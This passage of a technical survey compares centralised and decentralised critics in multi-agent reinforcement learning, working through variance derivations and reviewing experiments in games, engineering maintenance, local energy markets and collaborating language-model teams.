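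Both critics serve as baselines, and neither biases the advantage estimate. The controlled agents choose $a$ without seeing $h^u$, so their action is independent of $h^u$ given $h^c$. The average of $V(h^c,h^u)$ given $h^c$ is therefore $V(h^c)$ whichever action they take. If the return estimates are unbiased, both advantage estimates average to $A(h^c,a)$.

Their variances differ. For a fixed $h^c$ and $a$, $V(h^c)$ is a constant, and subtracting a constant removes no variance. $V(h^c,h^u)$ changes with the teammates' histories and can cancel some of the variation they cause in the return. Let $\hat Q_c$ and $\hat Q_j$ be the return estimates used with the controlled-history and joint-history critics, and $\hat A_c$ and $\hat A_j$ the resulting advantages. With exact critics,

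$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat A_c]-\mathrm{Var}[\hat A_j]=\Big(\mathrm{Var}[\hat Q_c]-\mathrm{Var}[\hat Q_j]\Big)+\Big(\mathrm{Var}[Q]-\mathrm{Var}[Q-V]\Big),$$

where $Q$ and $V$ in the last bracket are the joint-history values $Q(h^c,h^u,a)$ and $V(h^c,h^u)$. The first bracket is zero if both estimates are the complete sampled return. With GAE, its sign is harder to establish.

McAlinden and colleagues call the last bracket the baseline-cancellation term. It equals $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,V)-\mathrm{Var}(V)$, which is positive when

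$$\rho>\frac{\sigma_V}{2\sigma_Q}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between $Q$ and $V$ across the teammates' possible histories, and $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_V$ are their standard deviations. The joint-history critic reduces the noise for an action if the teammates who suit the policy as a whole also suit that action, unless $V$ varies far more than $Q$. An action that the policy almost always takes meets this condition, because $V$ is then nearly equal to that action's $Q$, but a rarely taken action may not.

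### The six-agent game

McAlinden and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with a game for two controlled and four uncontrolled agents. At every step each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the team gets 1 if all six match and 0 otherwise. At the start of an episode, the uncontrolled agents become a "mostly 0" team, where each chooses 0 with probability 0.9, or a "mostly 1" team, where each chooses 1 with probability 0.75. The two teams are equally likely. The controlled pair plays 0 together 80% of the time and 1 together 20% of the time. To do this, the pair must coordinate its random choices, as MAT-NAHT can.

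When the pair plays 0, it wins with probability $0.9^4=0.656$ alongside a mostly-0 team and $0.25^4=0.004$ alongside a mostly-1 team. Averaged over the pair's own choices, the expected reward per step is 0.525 with the first team and 0.066 with the second, or 0.296 overall. The values of later steps cancel in a one-step advantage estimate, so the controlled-history critic subtracts 0.296 from every reward, while the joint-history critic subtracts 0.525 or 0.066, depending on the team. The joint-history figures assume that the critic can identify the teammates' policy from their histories, which is impossible at the first step but soon becomes easy.

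For the action of playing 0 together, the joint-history critic cuts the variance of the advantage from 0.221 to 0.124. Chance within a given team contributes 0.115 in both cases. The rest comes from not knowing which team is present, and it falls from 0.106 to 0.009. On the last step of an episode, $\rho$ is 1, well above the threshold $\sigma_V/(2\sigma_Q)$ of 0.35, so the condition holds.

If the pair instead plays 0 only 20% of the time, the joint-history critic raises the variance of the estimate for the same action from 0.221 to 0.265. The policy now does better with mostly-1 teams, while playing 0 still does better with mostly-0 teams, so $\rho$ is −1. McAlinden and colleagues report a variance of 0.281, but the terms in their calculation add up to 0.265.

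The same arithmetic for the other action completes the comparison:

| Pair's policy | Action | Variance, controlled-history critic | Variance, joint-history critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays 0 in 80% of steps | Both play 0 | 0.221 | 0.124 |
| | Both play 1 | 0.133 | 0.258 |
| | Average, weighted by frequency | 0.204 | 0.151 |
| Plays 0 in 20% of steps | Both play 0 | 0.221 | 0.265 |
| | Both play 1 | 0.133 | 0.118 |
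| | Average, weighted by frequency | 0.151 | 0.147 |

The joint-history critic lowers the weighted average under both policies. McAlinden and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture about what typically happens. For exact critics and a common return estimate, however, it follows in one line, since the average of $Q$ over the policy's actions is $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,V)-\mathrm{Var}(V)\big]=2\,\mathrm{Var}(V)-\mathrm{Var}(V)=\mathrm{Var}(V)\ge 0.$$

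### From advantages to gradients

Lower average variance in the advantages does not guarantee a less noisy gradient, because the factor $\nabla\log\pi$ gives the most weight to rare actions, for which the joint-history critic may add noise.

In the six-agent game this is enough to reverse the result. If the controlled pair is treated as one agent with a single score for playing 0, and it plays 0 in 80% of steps, the variance of the one-step gradient estimate rises from 0.026 to 0.039 when the critic receives the teammates' histories. The value function is a poor baseline for such a lopsided policy. The optimal baseline of Kuba and colleagues, calculated separately for each type of uncontrolled team, would reduce the variance to about 0.024. Their analysis also implies that 0.006 of the variance would remain under any baseline, because the two types of team push the policy in opposite directions.

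Longer returns favour the joint-history critic. Suppose ten steps remain and the algorithm uses the full sampled return. The type of team now also affects nine later rewards, whatever the pair does at this step. The gradient variance is 0.89 with the controlled-history critic, which leaves all this variation in the advantage, and 0.26 with the joint-history critic, which removes it. GAE with $\lambda$ close to 1 resembles this case more than the one-step case, so a joint-history critic should usually help PPO when teammates differ in ways that persist through an episode.

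### Why the higher-variance theorem still holds

This does not contradict the theorem of Lyu and colleagues that centralised critics add variance. In their theorem, the exact action value multiplies the gradient directly, without a baseline, whereas McAlinden and colleagues subtract the critic's value from a sampled return.

The last step of the six-agent game shows both effects for the action of playing 0 together:

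| What multiplies the gradient | Variance |
|---|---|
| Exact $Q(h^c,a)$ | 0 |
| Exact $Q(h^c,h^u,a)$ | 0.106 |
| Sampled reward minus $V(h^c)$ | 0.221 |
| Sampled reward minus $V(h^c,h^u)$ | 0.124 |

The exact $Q(h^c,a)$ already averages over both types of team, so conditioning the critic on the type can only reintroduce the variation between them. A sampled reward, however, contains that variation whichever critic the algorithm uses, and a better-informed baseline can subtract some of it. The exact $Q(h^c,a)$ would be the least noisy choice, but an algorithm would have to learn it first, and PPO does not learn it.

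The inequality of Ebi and colleagues implies that the teammates' histories can also make the critic itself easier to train. On the last step of this game, the variance of the critic's targets falls from 0.208 to 0.156 when the critic can identify which team is present. An experiment that compares only final returns cannot separate this benefit from that of the better baseline.

### The experiments

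McAlinden and colleagues trained both MAT-NAHT and the centralised version of POAM with each kind of critic, using GAE throughout. In the six-agent game, where the best policy is to always play 0, both methods got close to that policy markedly faster with the joint-history critic.

In Stag Hunt, agents on a grid catch hares alone or stags in pairs, and the team receives a penalty if an agent tries to catch a stag alone. Stags are worth more, so the right choice depends on whether a teammate will help. With held-out teammates, the joint-history critic raised MAT-NAHT's average return by 0.50 ($p=0.011$), 0.38 ($p=0.0004$) and 0.27 ($p=0.018$) for three of the four teammate types. The gain of 0.20 for the fourth type was not significant ($p=0.43$).

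In the SMAC battle of 8 marines against 9, centralised POAM improved with all five types of held-out teammate:

| Algorithm that trained the teammates | Gain in return | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.77 | 0.0008 |
| Independent Q-learning | 0.59 | 0.006 |
| MAPPO | 0.54 | 0.009 |
| QMIX | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| VDN | 0.74 | 0.0006 |

On SMAC's usual 20-point scale, these gains are 3 to 5% of the maximum. MAT-NAHT showed no significant gain in this battle.

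The $p$-values are probably too small, because the tests treat every pairing of a controlled team with an uncontrolled team as a separate observation, and pairings that share a trained team are not independent. The direction of the results is more convincing, since the joint-history critic did at least as well as the controlled-history critic for every combination of task and method.

The theory assumes exact critics, and McAlinden and colleagues acknowledge that they have not linked lower variance in the advantages to faster learning. Their test teammates also came from the same distribution as the training teammates. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues had used a harder test for POAM, dividing the five algorithms between training and testing, and it still generalised better than IPPO. A joint-history critic might not do as well on that test, because better value estimates for familiar kinds of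 teammate need not produce a policy that can handle new ones. Such a critic also requires a record of what the uncontrolled teammates observed during training. A simulator can supply this for teammates that the designers trained themselves, but company B may not share its robots' sensor data.

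## Maintenance, energy markets and language models: tests outside games

Most of the experiments so far compare learning methods with each other, so they do not show how much a team loses by acting separately. Measuring that loss requires a near-optimal central controller for the same task. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) computes one for a maintenance problem small enough to allow it.

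### Maintaining a system of four components

Each of four components has its own agent. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at every step its agent does nothing, repairs it or inspects it, though inspections can be wrong. Repairs cost between 30 and 90, inspections cost between 3 and 8, and a fixed call-out cost encourages the agents to intervene at the same time. The team also incurs a penalty of 750 times the probability that the whole system fails. Each agent uses its past actions and inspections to calculate the probabilities of its own component's three damage states, and acts on those probabilities.

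The system works as long as at least $k$ of the four components work. It is a series system when $k=4$, since any component failure stops it, and a parallel system when $k=1$, since one working component is enough.

The main reference policy comes from SARSOP, a planning algorithm that knows the model and controls all four components with pooled information. The other reference is a tuned rule that inspects at fixed intervals and repairs above a set level of damage. Bhustali and colleagues trained nine methods ten times each. DDQN and JAC are learned central controllers that choose the joint action. DCMAC gives every agent the full information but chooses each action separately. IACC and IAC are actor-critic methods that learn from stored experience, IACC with a centralised critic and IAC with local ones. The table gives the extra cost of each method's best policy compared with SARSOP's:

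| Extra cost (%) | $k=1$, parallel | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$, series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned rule | 39.2 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 22.1 |
| DDQN | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| JAC | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| DCMAC | 6.8 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| IACC | 6.3 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| MAPPO | 7.4 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| QMIX | 12.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| VDN | 15.4 | 7.5 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| IAC | 14.9 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
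| IPPO | 8.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

On average, the four CTDE methods (IACC, MAPPO, QMIX and VDN) cost almost the same as the reference in the series system, but 1.9% more with $k=3$, 6.0% more with $k=2$ and 10.4% more in the parallel system. Bhustali and colleagues report a similar rise, from 0.3% to 10.3%, but their average also includes DCMAC and the two methods with local critics. The trend persisted in smaller systems and with a lower failure penalty.

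With $k=3$, both learned central controllers did worse than all four CTDE methods, so most of the gap there probably comes from imperfect learning. In the parallel system, the central controllers came within 1% of the reference.

The reference may not be optimal. In the parallel system, its cost is 50.41, while SARSOP's approximate lower bound on the optimal cost is 43.67, so the true loss from acting separately could be larger than the table shows. The researchers also tuned every method on the $k=3$ system, which may have inflated the gaps elsewhere.

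Centralising the critic helped a little. MAPPO did better than IPPO in three of the four systems, and IACC did better than IAC in all four. The only one of these eight differences above 1.5 percentage points was in the parallel system, where IAC cost 14.9% more than the reference and IACC 6.3% more. Bhustali and colleagues suggest that poor episodes had filled IAC's store of experience. IACC also learns from stored experience, so the centralised critic may have made it less vulnerable to this problem.

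### Why redundancy makes separate action costly

The gap between decentralised and centralised control depends on the system. Suppose two components have each failed with probability 1/2, and each agent sees only its own component. A repair costs 1 and a system failure costs 10. In a series system, which fails if either component fails, each agent should repair its component whenever it has failed. A central controller would do the same, so the average cost is 1 in both cases.

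In a parallel system, a central controller repairs one component only if both have failed, which costs 0.25 on average. Separate agents cannot do this, because neither knows whether the other's component still works. Their best plan is for one agent to repair its component whenever it has failed and for the other never to repair, which costs 0.5. A critic that sees both components can help them find this plan but cannot lower the cost further, because the agents need the missing information when they act, and the critic is no longer there.

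The maintenance results put an upper limit on this unavoidable loss. In the parallel system, the decentralised policy trained with IACC costs 6.3% more than the reference, so the best decentralised policy costs at most 6.3% more. The corresponding limits are 4.1% with $k=2$ and 1.7% with $k=3$. It is unknown how much of these gaps better training could remove.

DCMAC's results show that missing information does not explain all of the losses. Its agents see everything during execution, and a fully informed team can act optimally without randomness, so the agents could follow the best policy even though they choose actions separately. DCMAC still cost 6.8% more than the reference in the parallel system. Its best policy maintained only one component, whereas SARSOP's maintained two. In the Climb Game, where there is nothing to observe, DCMAC always settled on the payoff of 7 instead of 11. Both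 failures look like shadowed equilibria.

IACC's best policy for the parallel system avoids the information problem by having two agents repair their components every five steps, at staggered times, without ever inspecting them. The other two agents let theirs fail. Without inspections, an agent's estimate of its component's condition changes on a fixed schedule, so the agent can use it to time repairs. This makes the two repairing agents predictable to each other, but some of the repairs are unnecessary.

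VDN and QMIX also have a problem with redundancy. Suppose both components of a parallel pair have failed, repairs cost 5 and 3, and a system failure costs 100. The best choice is to make only the cheaper repair. But averaged over the other agent's two actions, repairing looks better than not repairing by 45 for the first agent and 47 for the second. VDN's additive fit therefore has both agents repair, at a cost of 8 instead of 3. In a series system, both agents should repair because both components must work.

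Bhustali and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that QMIX cannot represent the best joint action here either. A monotonic mixture can rank any joint action first, but in this case only by fitting the other payoffs very badly. With evenly distributed data, the fit with the least error gives the same value to making both repairs as to making either one alone, so training does not favour the cheapest option.

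### Local energy markets

One operator usually owns all the parts of an engineering system and can pool their data without anyone else's permission. In a local energy market, where households with solar panels and batteries trade electricity with their neighbours, the data belong to the households. Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026) asked in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* whether such a market needs central training.

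The study simulated a market on a standard 34-node test network, in which agents chose prices and quantities. It combined three training regimes (central training and execution, CTDE, and fully decentralised training) with three algorithms: PPO, an asynchronous version of PPO called APPO, and soft actor-critic, which rewards randomness in choosing actions.

Each agent observes indicators for the whole system, such as grid congestion, social welfare and reputation scores, and its reward depends partly on such indicators. The agents do not exchange messages. Salazar-Peña and colleagues argue that prices alone are a poor signal because they can synchronise the agents. For example, if a low price makes every household charge its battery at once, a local surplus becomes a shortage.

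APPO with fully decentralised training was the best configuration, achieving 91.7% of the central benchmark's coordination score. The central benchmark allocated energy most efficiently, with a peer-to-peer trade ratio of 0.6. Decentralised training reduced the variance of the grid balance by 31% compared with CTDE. Soft actor-critic, however, did very well with CTDE but failed with decentralised training.

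The lower variance is only a partial benefit, because the decentralised agents tended to import electricity. A neighbourhood that always imports the same amount has no variance but is never in balance. Steady imports are easier for the grid operator to plan for, but they do not meet the market's aim of matching local supply and demand.

A centralised critic would need data that participants have reason to keep private, such as the cost functions, battery states and preferences listed by Salazar-Peña and colleagues. Each household would also have to report its observations, actions and rewards at every trading interval during training, and these records can reveal when people are at home. Discarding the critic after training does not undo the disclosure. If tariffs change or new households join, the agents may need retraining, which would require households to share their data again.

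Training in a simulator with invented households avoids this problem, and the experiments were simulations, but the policies then depend on how closely the simulated households resemble real ones. Decentralised training also needs data, because someone has to calculate the congestion, welfare and reputation indicators. Neighbourhood totals do reveal less than a record for every battery. The indicators also complicate the comparison between regimes, because they give every agent some of the information it would otherwise get only through a centralised critic.

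### Teams of language models

Language models that work together can also be modelled as a Dec-POMDP. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each model as an agent and each complete response as one action. An agent's history consists of the prompts it has received and the responses it has written. The agents share a reward for the combined result, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes.

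One could also treat each token, a word or part of a word, as an action. Each step would then have far fewer possible actions, but an episode would have thousands of steps, and a reward for a single token would be a poor measure of the finished text. If each action is a complete response, the episode is short, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 200 tokens per response allow about $10^{1000}$ actions. This many actions makes both COMA's critic, which has one output for each of an agent's actions, and QMIX's ranking of individual actions impossible.

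A critic that estimates only the value of the joint history, like MAPPO's, is still possible. But it has to process everything the agents have read and written, so it usually needs to be a language model itself. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) describes a critic with access to the full transcript, tool logs and intermediate work, while each agent receives only a short extract during execution. The critic's input grows with every agent and every turn. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes a centralised critic as resource-intensive and unstable at the scale of language models.

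### Scoring answers against a group

Critic-free methods estimate the value of a history from several attempts at the same task. MAGRPO, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, samples $G$ joint answers and compares each return with the group's average:

$$\hat A^{(g)}=R^{(g)}-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R^{(j)}.$$

If four joint answers have returns of 3, 2, 2 and 1, the average is 2 and their advantages are 1, 0, 0 and −1. Every agent learns from the same advantage, so MAGRPO is a form of centralised training without a learned value function. With $G$ joint answers, including each answer's own return in the average shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of $1-1/G$ but doesn't change its direction. The method does not separate the agents' contributions. If one agent writes a correct helper function and the other misuses it, both receive the same negative advantage.

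In the first writing tests, two Qwen3 models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote separate parts of a summary or of an introduction to a scientific paper. After training, they earned 94.5% of the maximum return on the summaries and 93.1% on the introductions. A single untrained model with 4 billion parameters earned 36.7% and 44.9%, and took about three times as long. The reward measured relative length, shared vocabulary and transition words, so a high return is weak evidence of good writing.

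Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, later also trained the single model, using the single-agent version of group scoring. It reached 91.7% on summaries, close to the team's score. Most of the original gain therefore came from training on this reward, and the team's main benefit was speed: two small models working in parallel took 1.8 seconds, while the larger one took 4.1.

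The 2025 coding test used two 3-billion-parameter models, one to write a helper function and one to write the main function. On problems chosen because they divide naturally, the trained pair passed 71.2% of tests, or 75.0% when the models received error messages and could revise their code. The same models passed 40.1% without training, and a single trained 7-billion-parameter model passed 66.7%.

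Group scoring becomes harder when a task has several turns. If each sampled answer continues as its own conversation, the agents soon face different prompts. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that an answer may then score above the group's average only because its conversation had already gone better.

The alternative is to sample a new group from every history, so that the conversations branch like a tree. With $n$ agents, $K$ samples per history and $H$ turns, one episode requires

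$$N=\frac{nK(K^H-1)}{K-1}$$

responses. Two agents with four samples need 8 responses for one turn, 40 for two and 680 for four. An actor-critic method can learn from a single conversation, which needs only 8 responses for four turns.

Liu and colleagues show that if all branches are independent, the variance of the gradient estimate at turn $t$, counting from 0, falls by a factor of $K^{H-t}$. In practice, branches that begin with the same response are not independent. If most of the uncertainty comes from that first response, the variance falls only by a factor of about $K$, while the number of responses still grows exponentially.

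### One critic, separate critics or none

The 2026 experiments compared MAGRPO with actor-critic training, using either one centralised critic or a separate critic for each agent. The writing teams again consisted of two models with 1.7 billion parameters. The coding and Minecraft teams paired a model with 3 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. Coding took up to two turns and Minecraft took four. In Minecraft, the agents had to build lettering from limited materials, or a house while spiders attacked them. The results are averages over five runs:

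| Result (%) | MAGRPO | Separate critics | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, score | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Introductions, score | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Coding, pass rate | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Lettering, overlap with the target | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| House, overlap with the target | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

The choice between MAGRPO and a centralised critic hardly mattered for writing. In coding, MAGRPO almost matched the centralised critic but needed about 5,000 steps to stabilise instead of 2,000. The centralised critic's largest lead was in lettering. MAGRPO used only two samples per history in Minecraft because four would have required too much computation, so part of its deficit there is due to the small number of samples.

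Separate critics did worst in all three of the longer tasks. If the critics were exact, local and centralised ones would give the same average gradient, so this result must come from how well the critics learned or from noise in the updates. Liu and colleagues attribute it to non-stationarity, whose effects on a local critic build up over the turns. Sparse rewards add to the problem in coding, where one wrong token can make a program fail. The local critics failed even though they received the turn number and the team's last reward, which a decentralised learner often lacks.

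Critics made training slower. They raised memory use by only about a third, despite adding more language models, because MAGRPO, which has no critic, has to keep more samples in memory. A single centralised critic took less computation to update than two separate ones. These figures are for two small agents, so they do not show whether a critic would remain practical or stable with larger models and longer conversations.

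Teams did not always outperform a single model. One trained model with 7 billion parameters achieved 55.9% overlap on the house, more than any team, although it had only one turn. It achieved 49.8% on the lettering, where the best team received feedback between turns.

In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) try to make the critic's task easier by shortening its input. For each agent, a small recurrent network turns structured information, such as the agent's messages and local observations, into a compact summary. The agent uses its own summary when it acts, and the critic receives all the summaries instead of the full texts. After each episode, the algorithm creates labels for facts the agents could not observe and for their partners' actions. The network learns to predict these labels, which gives it a training signal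 at every turn even if the reward comes only at the end. In Minecraft, web search and tool use, the method did better than a plain centralised critic, especially in tasks with many turns.

The shortened input can bias the gradient. Chen and colleagues prove that a baseline computed from the summaries leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but their proof assumes that the gradient is computed with the full return. Their algorithm uses the one-step advantage instead, so if the summaries omit something that affects later rewards, the gradient can be wrong, much as it was with state values in Dec-Tiger.

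Critic-free training remains in use, and other researchers have tried to stabilise it. The usual single-agent formula, which *Dr. MAS* (2026) sets out for teams, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's returns. This can go wrong when an agent takes part in only some of the attempts. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, and a checking agent is active only in the last two. Before division, the checker's advantages are 0.25 and −0.75 if measured against the group's average of 0.75, but 0.5 and −0.5 if measured against its own average of 0.5. *Dr. MAS* therefore uses each agent's own reward statistics. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that this restores convergence where plain group scoring is unstable. *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large decentralised teams, trains with groups of eight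 complete attempts per task and no critic.

### Learning who communicates with whom

Value factorisation becomes practical for language models if the agents choose among a few ways of communicating instead of all possible texts. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents ACTS, a method that leaves the language models unchanged and trains small networks to decide when each of three agents should work alone, send its work to the others, request theirs or drop out. An agent can also send to or receive from only the most relevant partners. The reward is the final task score minus a penalty for the number of tokens used.

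As in QMIX, a monotonic mixing function combines the agents' values into a team value, but its weights depend on the current connections between agents as well as on the global state. Li and colleagues compared ACTS with Agent Q-Mix, an earlier method that uses QMIX for the same purpose but chooses partners by fixed rules. Averaged over nine benchmarks of coding, reasoning, general knowledge and mathematics, the results were:

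| Language model | One prompt, no team | Agent Q-Mix | ACTS | Tokens saved by ACTS compared with Agent Q-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 71.8% | 75.0% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.8% | 63.2% | 69.4% | 13.8% |

Some of the differences on individual benchmarks are small. With GPT-OSS-120B, ACTS beat Agent Q-Mix by one problem out of 30 on a 2025 mathematics contest. ACTS also changes both the choice of partners and the mixing function, so its overall lead does not measure what the shared value function contributed.

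Li and colleagues describe execution as decentralised, but an agent's values depend on the internal states of its teammates' small networks. The agents must therefore exchange these states before deciding whether to communicate. This is easy if one company runs the whole team on its own servers, but not if the agents belong to different organisations.

For a given state and set of connections, the mixing function is a weighted sum, so it has the same difficulty with redundancy as VDN. One agent sending or the other requesting is enough to open a connection. A sum cannot represent that sending is useless when the other agent is already requesting, so both agents may use their turn to open the same connection.
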